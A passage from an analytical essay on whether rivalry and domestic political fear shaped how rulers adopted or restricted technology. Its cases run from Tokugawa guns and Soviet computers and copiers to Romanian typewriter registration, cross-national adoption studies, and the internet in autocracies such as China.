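Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that a ruler without rivals wants to stop innovation. Unity makes a ban easier to enforce, whatever the ruler's reason for it. In a divided continent, every prince might want to ban an invention and still fail because its inventor could leave. Because China was unified, a group of officials could end the voyages in a few years, even though several emperors had wanted them.

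### How long the restraint lasted

Japan's controls on guns lasted about 250 years, but the shogunate was planning to mass-produce them within two years of Perry's arrival. China reacted more slowly. Its next dynasty, the Qing, lost the Opium War in 1842 but did not build modern arsenals and shipyards until the 1860s, after another defeat and a huge civil war. Restraint could therefore last for centuries, but only until a few years or decades after a strong foreign rival appeared.

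No ruler in either country took a useful weapon away from his own forces because he feared it. The shoguns kept their guns, and the Ming emperors who gave up ocean fleets mostly did so under pressure from officials who resented paying for them. These cases give little support to the idea that a secure autocrat would ban a powerful technology outright.

These cases better support a weaker claim, that such a ruler might let a technology stagnate. Japanese guns hardly changed for two centuries because the shogunate limited who could buy them and almost nobody needed better ones. A farmer, for example, could scare off a boar with a very old gun. The stagnation depended on this low private demand, and rulers would find it much harder to neglect a technology that merchants and manufacturers were eager to improve.

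## Computers and copying machines in the Soviet bloc

After 1945 the Soviet Union was in nearly the opposite position to Tokugawa Japan. It faced the richest rival any state has had, in an arms race that depended on calculation, and its leaders also feared what their own citizens might write and copy. The usual account, that rivalry pushed the state to acquire information technology while fear led it to keep that technology from the public, is roughly right about copying machines. It is less accurate about computers, which the state struggled to supply even to its own ministries.

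### The campaign against cybernetics

In 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, which treated control and communication in animals and machines as a single subject. In May 1950 Boris Agapov, science editor of Moscow's *Literary Gazette*, ridiculed Wiener and the American craze for "thinking machines". The historian Slava Gerovitch (2015) concludes in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* that Agapov had not read the book and had taken what he knew from an issue of *Time*. Other writers interpreted his article as an official signal and joined the attack. Libraries withdrew *Cybernetics*, and in 1954 a standard dictionary of philosophy described the subject as a "reactionary pseudoscience". Some critics also called it a weapon of American militarism, which was hard to reconcile with calling it a pseudoscience.

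In *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, the media historian Benjamin Peters (2012) thinks the Soviet critics of cybernetics were motivated mainly by hostility to America, and he finds no direct evidence that Stalin took part. Their campaign was probably not an attempt by the regime to suppress computers, although it looks like one. In the same years Soviet ideologues also attacked classical genetics, relativity and an American theory of chemical bonds, none of which could help anyone overthrow a government.

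The campaign did not stop the Soviet Union from building computers. In January 1950, four months before Agapov's article, the government had two secret teams compete to build a large computer for military calculations. Strela, a room-sized machine, won in 1954. The Soviet Union made seven of them and used them to help design the hydrogen bomb and to simulate nuclear strikes. The engineers attended political lectures against cybernetics but continued their work. They wrote "storage" instead of "memory" because a machine with a memory might sound like one that could think. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*, they were under orders both to "criticize and destroy" Western science and to "overtake and surpass" it.

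Military scientists also ended the campaign against cybernetics. In 1952 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, found a copy of *Cybernetics* in the secret library of a design bureau at the ministry that was building Strela, and decided it was serious science. He and his former teacher, Aleksei Lyapunov, offered an article to *Problems of Philosophy*, which was still publishing attacks on the subject. The editors agreed to print it if the Communist Party gave permission. Party officials told the two men that the official line had to change, but not overnight, and suggested they give public lectures first. The article appeared in August 1955. Its third author was Sergei Sobolev, a leading mathematician in the nuclear weapons programme, whose reputation made the article hard to attack. Six years later the party's new programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would build communism.

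Stalin's death in March 1953 made this reversal much easier, so rivalry was not its only cause. But rivalry explains why the computers existed before the reversal and why the people who defended them had so much standing.

### Air defence

Both superpowers needed computers to defend against nuclear attack, because people could not plot the paths of bombers and missiles quickly enough by hand. In the 1950s the United States built SAGE, a network of radars and computers that directed fighters towards incoming bombers. Kitov, by then at the Soviet defence ministry's Computer Centre No. 1, oversaw the M-100, a machine for processing radar data. Another Soviet computer, the M-40, guided an interceptor that destroyed a ballistic missile's warhead over Kazakhstan in March 1961.

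The armed forces had money for such projects and did not want to share it. In the mid-1960s, civilian economists asked the defence ministry to let them use the network it was building. According to Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), its officials replied that the military got all the money it asked for and the economists got none, and that "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money."

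### The national network that failed

In 1959 Kitov had already proposed a nationwide chain of military computer centres that would do economic planning in peacetime. Gerovitch, in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, says that the military refused to mix the two functions. Kitov then sent the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a second plan, known as the "Red Book", which sharply criticized the defence ministry for its slowness with computers. In June 1960 he lost his post and his party membership, as a colleague recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Remembering Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov*. He had gone over his superiors' heads to criticize their ministry, so his punishment is poor evidence that anyone feared networks.

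Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kiev, spent the next two decades on a larger version, the All-State Automated System, or OGAS. He wanted one main computer centre in Moscow, about 200 in other cities and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Factories would send in figures on stocks and output, and the computers would work out a consistent plan for the whole economy. Glushkov estimated that the system would cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years.

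He presented the plan to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970, a year after the United States had launched ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The general secretary, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, had promised their support, according to the New East Digital Archive, but neither attended. The finance minister objected and, according to the podcast The History of Computing (2020), was also quarrelling over which ministry would own the system. The Politburo let the ministries computerize but did not fund the network that would have connected them.

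Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, blames "widespread unregulated competition among self-interested institutions" for this and other failures between 1959 and 1989. In his summary, capitalists built ARPANET by pooling public money and research as socialists would, while socialists behaved like capitalists. In *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, he told Hutchings that he disagrees with the sociologist Manuel Castells, who thought a hierarchical state was inherently incompatible with networks. Peters thinks the Soviet economy was a hierarchy only on paper, and that in practice ministries bargained, hid information and ignored one another.

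Others give more weight to the hierarchy. Santos Junior (2024), in *A Internyet comunista*, blames excessive centralization and opposition from some ministries. Gerovitch argues that computerized planning threatened the established power structure, so officials at every level reviewed and reorganized it until it stopped.

Factory managers and ministries that hid spare capacity from planners had reason to resist a computer network that reported stocks and output accurately, because it would have ended the practice. Suppose a factory could make 120 lorries a month but had a target of 100. Its manager would prefer to report 100, collect the bonus and keep the spare capacity for a bad month, because planners who learned the true figure would raise the target.

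This was a kind of political resistance, but it came from officials below the rulers. OGAS would not have let ordinary citizens publish anything, and if it had worked, the Politburo would have known more about its own country. The leaders may have worried about economic reform in general, especially after they sent tanks to stop Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968, but there is little sign that they feared the network itself. As with the Ming voyages, officials obstructed a project that might have served the rulers.

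The ministries then built separate, incompatible systems. Gerovitch reports that the economy's paperwork grew from about 4 billion documents a year in the early 1970s to 800 billion by the mid-1980s. The increase is so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Americans meanwhile took Soviet plans more seriously than Soviet ministers did. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would bring "a tremendous advantage". A CIA report in 1966 identified 350 Soviet computer centres that might become nodes in a national network. Most had only one computer, which was not connected to any other. The Moscow institute founded in 1963 to design the system got its first computer in 1967 and had to install it in a local school. Jerome Wiesner, who had just stepped down as Kennedy's science adviser, visited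 the Soviet Union in 1964 and found only one modern automated factory, which bottled champagne. Governments evidently respond to what they believe about their rivals, and those beliefs may be badly wrong.

### Samizdat and the machines that made it

Soviet leaders had a much clearer reason to fear copying. From the late 1950s, readers spread banned poems, novels and political reports by typing them out, a practice known as *samizdat*, or self-publishing. Typists made several copies at once by putting carbon paper between sheets of thin paper. The songwriter Alexander Galich sang that an Erika, an East German typewriter, made four copies, and that four were enough.

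Four typed copies of a banned text were enough to spread it because readers typed more. If every recipient made another four copies, the text would exist in 84 copies after three rounds (4 + 16 + 64). But retyping a novel took weeks, and each round exposed more people to arrest. Soviet courts could impose up to seven years in prison or a labour camp for anti-Soviet propaganda. One person with a photocopier could make the same 84 copies in a day or so, without trusting any of the readers.

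Soviet institutions kept their copiers in locked rooms, and staff needed permission to use them. The physicist Vladimir Fridkin, who built an early Soviet photocopier in Moscow in the 1950s, later recalled that the KGB, the security police, had it destroyed because visitors to his laboratory might copy forbidden material. Soviet factories still made copiers for offices because the government wanted the machines, provided it could monitor who used them.

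Romania went further and registered typewriters, as it had tried to do early in the communist period. *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950* (1950), an unverified CIA report, quoted an informant who said that owners of typewriters and duplicators had to register them with the militia (the police) so that the authorities could confiscate machines from people they distrusted and stop a flood of anti-government leaflets.

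Nicolae Ceaușescu's government issued a new decree in 1983, effective 28 April. Its stated purpose was again to stop anti-communist leaflets, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. Shops did not sell typewriters, and owners had to register theirs every year and explain why they needed them, according to the Associated Press's *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014). Owners also had to take their machines to a police station each year to show that nobody had tampered with the keys, according to an account from the 1980s published by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media.

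Typewriters wear unevenly, so one might print a chipped "e" and another might set its "t" slightly too high. Police who held a sample page from every registered machine could compare a leaflet with the samples and find the typewriter's owner.

Romania had less samizdat than other communist countries. Radio Romania International's *The underground press in communist Romania* attributes this to Ceaușescu's political police, who were the most repressive in the bloc. They used informers and searches as well as typewriter samples, so it is hard to tell how much typewriter registration contributed. The same government had been making large computers under a French licence since about 1970. It could keep these in a few guarded buildings, whereas people could hide typewriters at home.

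### Personal computers

By the early 1980s computers were also small enough to fit under a bed, and Soviet authorities were cautious about connecting them to the outside world. In 1982 the biochemist Anatole Klyosov began taking part in international computer conferences from a Moscow research institute, and for several years he was the only person who used its connection, according to Global Voices' *How the Soviet Union Sent Its First Man to the Internet in 1982* (2015). In *Anatole Klyosov*, published by Johnson's Russia List, he recalls foreign colleagues asking him, "Will they jail you or not?" Nobody jailed him, and the officials seem mostly to have forgotten about him.

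The Soviet government didn't treat computers as contraband. In 1983 the Soviet magazine *Radio* began printing plans for a computer that hobbyists could build at home. Censors would surely have stopped this if they had feared home computers. Without a printer or modem, a home computer was not much use for spreading leaflets. But most people couldn't get a computer. BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016) describes children in the 1980s hunting for machines in offices and universities to try out their programs.

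### Did the restrictions make the Soviet Union fall behind?

Many Western observers in the 1980s thought the Soviet Union was losing the technological race because it would not trust its people with information. The gap itself was large. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had 5,500 working computers and the United States had 62,500, according to The Digital Antiquarian's *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017). That is about 13 times as many per person. In the late 1980s there was roughly one telephone line for every ten Soviet citizens, compared with one for every two Americans.

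But the gap in computers was already huge in 1970, when hardly any private person in either country could have owned one. American computers belonged to companies, universities and government agencies. The equivalent Soviet organizations were all state bodies, and they were short of computers even though the government wanted to computerize them. In 1968 all of Lithuania had nine computers. A state planning institute had to wait four years for one slow machine, a delay that fear of the public can't explain.

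Central planning explains the Soviet Union's shortage of computers better than political fear does. The BESM-6, a Soviet computer of the 1960s, came close to the best Western machines, but factories built only about 350 of them in twenty years. Plant managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, so few wanted to halt production to install a new system. The same incentives held back Soviet cars and washing machines, which posed no threat to the regime.

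Western export controls also made it harder for the Soviet bloc to catch up in computing. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated these controls through a committee called CoCom, which limited sales of advanced computers to the bloc. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964, and the first copies appeared in the early 1970s. Copying gave them access to a great deal of existing software, but it also made them start each generation years late. Export controls don't explain, however, why the Soviet Union made so few of the computers it had designed itself.

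Political restrictions probably did more harm in the 1980s, when Western office workers and hobbyists were finding uses for small computers that no planner had thought of. Secrecy had done harm earlier by keeping military advances out of civilian industry, but the armed forces had reasons to keep secrets from the Americans as well as from the public. Soviet scientists did some of their best work under much harsher repression, and Peters cites the historian Loren Graham, who found that the health of Soviet science depended more on funding than on freedom. Restrictions probably contributed to the Soviet lag, but less than planning did.

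### Gorbachev and the collapse

Mikhail Gorbachev became party leader in March 1985 and wanted to modernize the economy. That September the government made computing a compulsory school subject, although many pupils had to learn it without a computer. From 1987 Klyosov could work from his Moscow flat on a computer he had bought in the United States. The government stopped jamming foreign radio stations, dropped most of its controls on photocopiers in 1989 and abolished press censorship in 1990.

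Foreign competition was one reason for the change. A few hundred guarded computers had been enough to design bombs and guide interceptors, but by the 1980s the economic benefits came from putting computers on millions of desks. The same rivalry that had justified reserving computers for the state now gave it a reason to spread them. This was an early form of what later writers called the dictator's dilemma.

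Whether better communications then helped to destroy the regime is disputed. The best-known evidence comes from August 1991, when hardliners detained Gorbachev in a coup attempt that collapsed within three days. They closed newspapers and took control of television but overlooked Relcom, a computer network started by engineers at the Kurchatov Institute, the nuclear research centre. Relcom's users passed news between cities and abroad. They used ordinary analogue telephone lines, according to a correction on the Internet History mailing list's *How the Soviet Union Sent Its First Man to the Internet in 1982*.

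Relcom had few users, though, and Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance, learned only months later that it had been carrying the news. The refusal of soldiers and KGB commandos to storm the Russian parliament building mattered far more.

Photocopiers are an even weaker explanation in the Soviet case, because most of them stayed locked up until after Gorbachev allowed contested elections. The leadership chose to relax its control, and much of the new communication resulted from that choice. Poland better supports the view that copying mattered. Underground printers there used duplicators smuggled from the West to help keep the banned trade union Solidarity alive through the 1980s.

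Romania kept its typewriter controls to the end of Ceaușescu's rule, but they did not prevent his overthrow in December 1989. Romanians heard about a massacre in Timișoara that month from foreign radio. On 21 December, Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest to show that he was still in charge, and state television was broadcasting it live when the crowd began to jeer.

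## Do states adopt technology faster when rivals press them?

In Russia and Japan, foreign pressure came within a few years of a change of ruler, so it is hard to tell which made the difference. Comparing many countries over a long period partly avoids this problem. The largest such comparison, Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* (*World Politics*, 2021), covers twenty technologies in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. It finds that countries adopted technology faster when power was spread more evenly among states. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that foreign threats discourage rulers from blocking technology, though the finding describes the pace of adoption worldwide, not the choices of individual rulers.

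### Measuring technology and rivalry

The technologies include railways, ships, steelmaking, electricity, telephones, tractors, computers and mobile phones. For each country and year, Milner and Solstad counted units per person, such as telephones or kilometres of track, and calculated how fast the number was growing. They added about 16,000 observations to a dataset built by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, for a total of more than 90,000. They dropped a technology once its use began to fall in the leading country, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would not appear to be falling behind.

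To measure rivalry, they used an index of how concentrated power is among states. It is calculated from each state's average share of six world totals: population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. The index is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if one state has everything. In a world of four states, one with 70% and three with 10% each, the index would be 0.6. The actual index has stayed between 0.22 and 0.42 for two centuries.

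Milner and Solstad use a formal model to explain why an even spread of power would speed up adoption. A government decides how strongly to support a new technology, and the lowest level of support is blocking it. Firms that would lose from the technology offer the government money or political support to hold it back, while consumers offer support to promote it. Technology makes the country stronger, and the country may then get into a dispute with another state. If one side is much stronger, the weaker side backs down, but if they are close in strength, both may risk a conflict.

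Suppose possible opponents are spread evenly over a 20-point scale of strength, and a technology adds one point to a country's strength. Adopting it lifts the country past 5% of them. If the same opponents are packed into 10 points, it lifts the country past 10%. The technology is worth more when rivals are close together in strength, so the government supports it more. Firms that dislike the technology also resist it less, because a national defeat would hurt them too.

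The government in the model wants security and domestic support, but neither the public nor the generals can overthrow it. The model therefore includes the competing pressures of foreign danger and lobbying, but not a ruler's fear of losing power at home.

### The size of the effect

Milner and Solstad compared the growth of each technology in each country with that year's concentration index. They controlled for regime type, recent wars and civil wars, and the technology's use in other countries, weighted by distance. When the index falls from 0.28 to 0.24, a typical change, average growth rises from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. This shortens the time it takes for a technology's use to double from about 17 years to about 13. Comparable changes in regime type, war or civil war had smaller effects.

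The index has only one value a year, the same for every country, so the huge number of observations makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Milner and Solstad also averaged the data across countries, leaving one observation for each of 188 years. In these averages, concentration alone accounted for about 40% of the variation in the world's pace of adoption. Controlling for the world's average level of democracy cut the estimated effect of concentration by about a third. Like democracy and concentration, shipping costs and other factors change slowly, and they might explain part of the remaining effect.

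In timing tests, past changes in concentration helped to predict later adoption, even after controlling for past adoption, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration. Growth in technology is therefore unlikely to have driven the concentration index in the short run. A third factor could still have changed the index first and adoption a few years later, and Milner and Solstad acknowledge that such tests can't establish causation.

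The result held in many other checks, including those for major and minor powers, for countries inside and outside Europe, and for the twentieth century alone. It also held when the top four states' share of power replaced the index, and when each country's own power was left out of the calculation.

### Whether the pressure comes from rivals

The index may be a poor measure of danger. Concentration explains only about 1% of the variation in the share of states entering a dispute each year. Milner and Solstad's online appendix does show that the world had more wars and disputes when power was less concentrated, but the number of states also grew greatly over the period, and more states can have more disputes without any of them being less safe.

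More immediate military threats also made less difference than the theory might suggest. A typical increase in the growth of military spending by neighbours and great powers was associated with only about a quarter of a percentage point of extra adoption a year, compared with 1.3 points for concentration. An autocrat presumably worries more about neighbouring armies than about the world distribution of steel production, so the smaller number is probably the better guide to how autocrats behave.

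Power can also be concentrated in a world of hostile rivals. A world split evenly between two hostile superpowers would score about 0.7 on the index, far above any real value. During the Cold War, adoption was about 1.8 points a year slower than concentration alone would predict, even though the two leading states were in an arms race. Milner and Solstad suggest that concentration might slow adoption without weakening demand, because a few dominant states can more easily agree to withhold technology from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. If this explains much of the effect, some governments went without technologies because nobody would sell to them.

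Milner and Solstad's case study is Sweden, where parliament had refused for more than 25 years to pay for railways. Private schemes had failed, and large landowners feared the political effects of industry. One objection was that trains might spread cholera. The Crimean War began in October 1853 and dominated parliament's sessions when it met the next month. Parliament soon agreed to build main lines at public expense. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Swedes had known for years that trains could carry troops, but the war made defence more urgent.

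Sweden's case is good evidence that a foreign scare can overcome domestic resistance, especially since Sweden, unlike Russia, had neither lost the war nor changed its king. It is weaker evidence for the worldwide theory. Between 1845 and 1853 the concentration index fell by only a third of a standard deviation, which by Milner and Solstad's estimate would add less than half a percentage point a year to adoption. A war near Sweden's old enemy, Russia, seems a more likely cause.

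### Threats abroad against tensions at home

Milner and Solstad studied adoption because most countries import nearly all their technology. They found no link between concentration and the invention of their twenty technologies. But Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, thinks foreign threats encourage invention, provided they outweigh conflicts at home. He calls this condition "creative insecurity" and set out the theory in his 2016 book, *The Politics of Innovation*.

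Taylor, like Acemoglu, thinks the losers from innovation use politics to slow it down. A foreign threat gives a government a reason to overrule the losers, because domestic industry can build weapons or earn the foreign currency to buy them. The threat can also be economic, since a country that imports most of its food and fuel has to sell something abroad to pay for them.

In *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?*, Taylor (2018) places countries on a scale from mainly domestic tension to mainly external threat. Strikes, inequality and a recent civil war move a country towards the domestic end, while dependence on imported food and energy and a long record of foreign conflict move it towards the external end. He measures innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cite. Across some thirty countries, those closer to the external end generally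 innovated more. His strongest examples are Israel and Taiwan, which he contrasts with Mexico, a country with few foreign enemies and many internal disputes.

One item on the domestic side of the scale is a military dictatorship that opposes science and defends the status quo. This item matters most for a study of autocrats, but it makes the test partly circular, because a regime's hostility to science contributes to the score used to predict poor innovation.

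Mark Robbins, then a doctoral student, criticized Taylor's theory in Queen's Policy Review's *Security and Insecurity* (2018). He pointed out that Turkey innovated little even though it was internally stable and faced serious foreign threats for most of the period, and he listed North Korea, Iran, Libya and pre-2003 Iraq as further exceptions. He also suspected that Taylor had reversed cause and effect. The United States was in more than 150 militarized disputes between 1970 and 2012, but hardly because anyone threatened to conquer it. Well-run countries may innovate more and then become more assertive abroad.

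Taylor's theory is hard to refute because nobody can directly observe how rulers weigh foreign threats against domestic ones, so its defenders can adjust perceived threats after the fact. Taylor could answer, for example, that North Korea's rulers fear their own people more than they fear Washington. A blog review, *The Politics of Innovation* (2017), makes a similar complaint, although it admires the book and notes that Taylor treats his cases as checks on plausibility. Measuring innovation by patents is another problem, because states rarely patent their weapons. North Korea's missile programme is the kind of innovation the theory predicts, but it would barely appear in patent data.

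Taylor's successes also had American protection, unlike most of Robbins's exceptions. Israel, Taiwan and South Korea could send students to American universities and buy American equipment, while North Korea, Iran, Libya and Iraq were under sanctions for much of the time. Taylor and Jon Schmid later reported that security ties with the United States had a positive effect on innovation, according to an abstract published by Georgia Tech. Insecurity may therefore promote innovation mainly when a threatened country also has a rich ally.

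### Lobbies that rivalry did not overcome

Blocking by industries that stand to lose money can look much like blocking by a frightened ruler. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2006) estimates the effect of such lobbies without observing any lobbying. Comin and Hobijn reasoned that an old industry can delay a new technology only if it competes closely with the old one. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, so lobbying could not have saved the couriers. The telephone was a much smaller improvement on the telegraph, so telegraph companies had a chance of delaying it.

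If lobbies matter, governments that are easy to lobby should be slow to adopt the telephone, which had a close predecessor in the telegraph, but no slower than others to adopt the telegraph itself. Comin and Hobijn found this pattern in data on twenty technologies in 23 rich countries since 1788. Military rule and weak democracy slowed the adoption of technologies that had a close predecessor more than they slowed the adoption of others. They estimate that lobbies account for about half the variation between countries in how far such technologies had spread. The results for regime type are weaker in some versions of the analysis that allow for fixed differences between countries.

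Their two historical cases suggest that rivalry doesn't reliably overcome resistance to technology. In late nineteenth-century China, boat owners and officials who profited from canal traffic obstructed railways, and opponents blew up bridges. Although foreign armies had repeatedly beaten China, it had only 829 km of track by 1899, a length Spain had reached 45 years earlier. In Japan, the military government of 1932–1945 protected domestic telephone makers from foreign competitors. Japan had just caught up with France in telephones per person, but it then fell behind again until 1960. Wartime shortages must explain part of the gap, but the government evidently didn't welcome the best foreign equipment even while preparing for and then fighting a major war.

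### Autocracies and democracies

Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technology slightly faster as they became more democratic, but they did not test whether autocracies respond more or less to rivals, leaving that to later research. Taylor shows that democracy isn't enough for innovation by listing twenty long-standing democracies, from India to Norway, that are not leading innovators. Democracy wasn't necessary either, since Taiwan and South Korea began their rise under dictators. These findings don't show how strongly dictators react to threats.

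The most direct evidence concerns mass education rather than machines. Education can produce better soldiers, but also the better-organized opponents that Acemoglu and Robinson mentioned. *Education and military rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2019) covers European countries over 150 years and a wider group since the Second World War. Countries invested more in education when they faced military threats, and the response was stronger in democracies.

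France shows both the idea and the difficulty of testing it. Prussia defeated France at Sedan in 1870, and French governments greatly expanded primary schooling in the 1880s. But the defeat also led to a republic replacing the emperor, so either the defeat or the change of regime could explain the expansion. To separate threats from domestic politics, *Education and Military Rivalry* (Aghion, Persson and Rouzet, 2012), an earlier version of the study, used changes in commodity prices and rivalries in a country's neighbourhood to identify threats that the country's own school policy was unlikely to have caused, and the results held.

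Aghion and colleagues also found that democracy by itself was associated with less investment in education. Together, the two findings suggest that autocracies depended less than democracies on foreign threats as a reason to build schools. This fits poorly with the idea that rulers accept dangerous reforms only under pressure from abroad. Autocrats may have had their own uses for schools, which can teach loyalty as well as reading.

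### Military and civilian technology

None of the twenty technologies Milner and Solstad studied is a weapon, although an army can use most of them. When they left out televisions and cash machines, the two they thought least useful against a foreign enemy, the effect of concentration grew by about 20%. They took this as a sign that governments were responding to military need.

Their other checks point the opposite way. Armies depend on trucks, ships, aircraft and cars, so leaving these out should have weakened the effect of rivalry, but the effect grew by nearly 40%. Leaving out communications technologies weakened it by about the same amount. Telephones, radios and the internet are the items on the list that a nervous ruler would most want to control, yet rulers with rivals seem to have adopted them anyway. This could be a coincidence of timing, since mobile phones and the internet spread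 very quickly after the Cold War, mainly because they became cheap.

### Slower adoption, or none?

When concentration was one standard deviation above average, the use of a typical technology still grew by about 2.9% a year, enough to double in 24 years. Within the historical range, weaker rivalry was associated with slower adoption, but adoption did not stop on average. Rulers in individual countries may still have blocked a technology completely.

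The estimate is not reliable for a world without rivals. The regression line reaches zero growth when the index is about 0.41, close to the highest value on record. It implies that technology use would shrink by some 20% a year if one state held all the world's power, which is absurd. The line already fits badly near the top of the range, because concentration jumped after the world wars and adoption in those years was faster than the index would predict.

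The models don't settle the question either. In Milner and Solstad's model, a government with no foreign enemies still allows some adoption as long as both firms and consumers pay for influence, but this result follows from how they set up the lobbying. Comin and Hobijn assume that barriers to adoption eventually fail, because in their experience barriers always have.

That experience comes from countries that could see a technology working elsewhere. Foreign inventions account for around 90% of technology-based productivity growth in most countries, according to research that Milner and Solstad cite. A Swedish member of parliament in 1853 could visit an English railway, and a Japanese telephone engineer could order American parts. A ruler with no rivals might have no foreign example to copy, and would have to decide whether to develop a technology that nobody had built.

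## The internet under authoritarian rule

The internet reached most autocracies in the 1990s as a working foreign technology that was visibly making other countries richer. Rulers could not gain much from it if they locked it away, as Soviet institutions had done with photocopiers, because a network becomes more useful as more people join. But letting the public join meant giving millions of people a cheap way to publish to strangers and organize with them.

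All but a few autocrats accepted that risk. The evidence is better than for any earlier technology that threatened regimes, because nearly all autocrats faced the choice within about ten years and researchers can count internet users and deleted posts.

### The dictator's dilemma

George Shultz, the US secretary of state, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1985 that totalitarian governments could either stifle information technology and fall further behind, or allow it and see their control erode. He thought they would eventually have to allow it, because nobody could keep the technology out forever.

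Christopher Kedzie of the RAND Corporation popularized the phrase "dictator's dilemma" in a 1997 report. He had run organizations in Ukraine and Uzbekistan that used information technology to support reform. In 1995 he predicted that repressive regimes would be less able to hide their misdeeds, according to Elon University's collection of early forecasts about the internet. His main evidence was that countries with more email connections in 1993 also had more political freedom. Milner notes in *The Digital Divide* (2006) that Kedzie did not claim to know which caused the other.

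The dilemma assumes that a modern economy needs open communication and that open communication weakens a dictator. A government doesn't face this dilemma if it can block the traffic that threatens it without losing much of the economic benefit.

Political scientists also use the term "dictator's dilemma" for a different problem. Ronald Wintrobe argued in 1998 that repression makes people hide their discontent, which leaves a dictator less secure because he no longer knows how unpopular he is. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) examine this version with a formal model in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* The internet might make Wintrobe's problem easier, since a ruler can read people's complaints online, even as it makes Shultz's harder.

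### Which autocracies let the internet in

Milner found a large gap between democracies and autocracies in the internet's first decade, including in the average share of the population online in 2000.

| Countries | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Middle income | 6% | 2% |
| High income | nearly 30% | 17% |
| All | 12% | 2% |

She then followed countries from 1991 to 2001 to see whether internet use grew faster when a country's institutions became more democratic. She controlled for income, population, urbanization and the spread of the internet elsewhere. Each one-point move towards democracy on a 21-point scale was associated with about 3% more users, so a ten-point move would be associated with about a third more. This difference is far smaller than the sixfold gap in the overall averages.

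Milner argues that autocrats had a stronger motive than democratic leaders to slow the internet's spread, and more ways to do it. Jordan taxed access heavily and told its telephone monopoly to keep prices high, and fewer than 30,000 Jordanians were online around 2000. Cuba let only a few institutions connect. Some of the delay was probably unintended. Autocrats cannot credibly promise to leave a new industry alone, so private companies hesitate to invest in it.

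Being at war made no measurable difference to adoption. This is only weak evidence about security competition, since a state can fear its neighbours for decades without fighting them.

Democracies' lead in internet adoption may have been temporary. Stier argues in *Internet diffusion and regime type* (2017) that democracies adopted the internet first because they were better at innovation, and that autocracies adopted it at similar rates once its economic benefits outweighed the political risk.

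Rød and Weidmann (2015), in *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, studied only autocracies, 81 of them, between 1993 and 2010. They found that internet use grew faster in those that censored the press more. With ten more points of censorship, on a scale from 0 to 100, the share of people online grew by about a third of a percentage point more each year, at a time when the average share was only about 5%. Rød and Weidmann used censorship as a sign of how much rulers worried about public opinion. If rulers had seen the internet mainly as a threat, the most worried should have been the slowest to extend it.

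The method compares each country with itself over time, so the result means that a country's internet access grew faster in years when its government controlled the press more tightly. Internet growth did not predict later censorship, which makes it less likely that governments were censoring more because the internet had arrived.

The likely explanation is that the internet also helps the police. A state telephone company can see who its subscribers are and what they read. A user who reaches a blocked page learns that the government disapproves of it and may be watching. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, innovation never directly strengthens a ruler's hold on power, but the internet apparently did for some rulers.

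Rød and Weidmann also found that internet use had no effect on democratization in either direction. Between 2006 and 2010, autocracies with below-average internet use had 11 shifts towards democracy and none towards harsher rule. Those with above-average use had seven shifts towards democracy and eight towards harsher rule. These numbers are too small to show that the internet helps dictators, but they fit badly with Shultz's expectation that control would inevitably erode.

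### China connects

China got its first full connection to the internet in April 1994, through a slow line for researchers in Beijing. The army had crushed the Tiananmen protests less than five years earlier, and the Soviet Union had since collapsed, so the party's leaders had new reasons to worry about open communication. They promoted the internet anyway, but in February 1996 the government ordered all international traffic to pass through the telecommunications ministry's gateways. Few people were online at the time, so hardly anyone lost anything. China had about 620,000 internet users in late 1997, more than 700 million in 2016 and about 1.1 billion in 2025.

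Michael Chase and James Mulvenon, whom Milner quotes, thought the party took the risk because its leaders believed the internet would drive growth, which they saw as the basis of their legitimacy. They also quoted the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, which called network technology a yardstick of a country's "comprehensive national strength". The party therefore had reason to adopt the internet both to stay in power and to avoid falling behind other countries.

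It is hard to say what China would have done about the internet without rivals. An army needs its own networks, but it doesn't need the public to be online. The case for public access was mostly economic, and a government that relied on growth for support would have wanted that growth even without rivals.

China's Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, has operated since 2003. Around 2016 it blocked 12 of the world's 100 busiest websites and nine of the 20 leading news sites. Domestic sites are easier to control, because the government can fine or close a company that fails to remove forbidden posts. It has since made companies responsible for what their AI chatbots write too. Blocking Facebook and Google also protected Chinese companies from competition, which left users on sites whose owners had a strong incentive to obey the government. In 2017, all ten of the most visited sites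 in China were domestic, compared with four of the top ten in Hong Kong.

### What the censors delete

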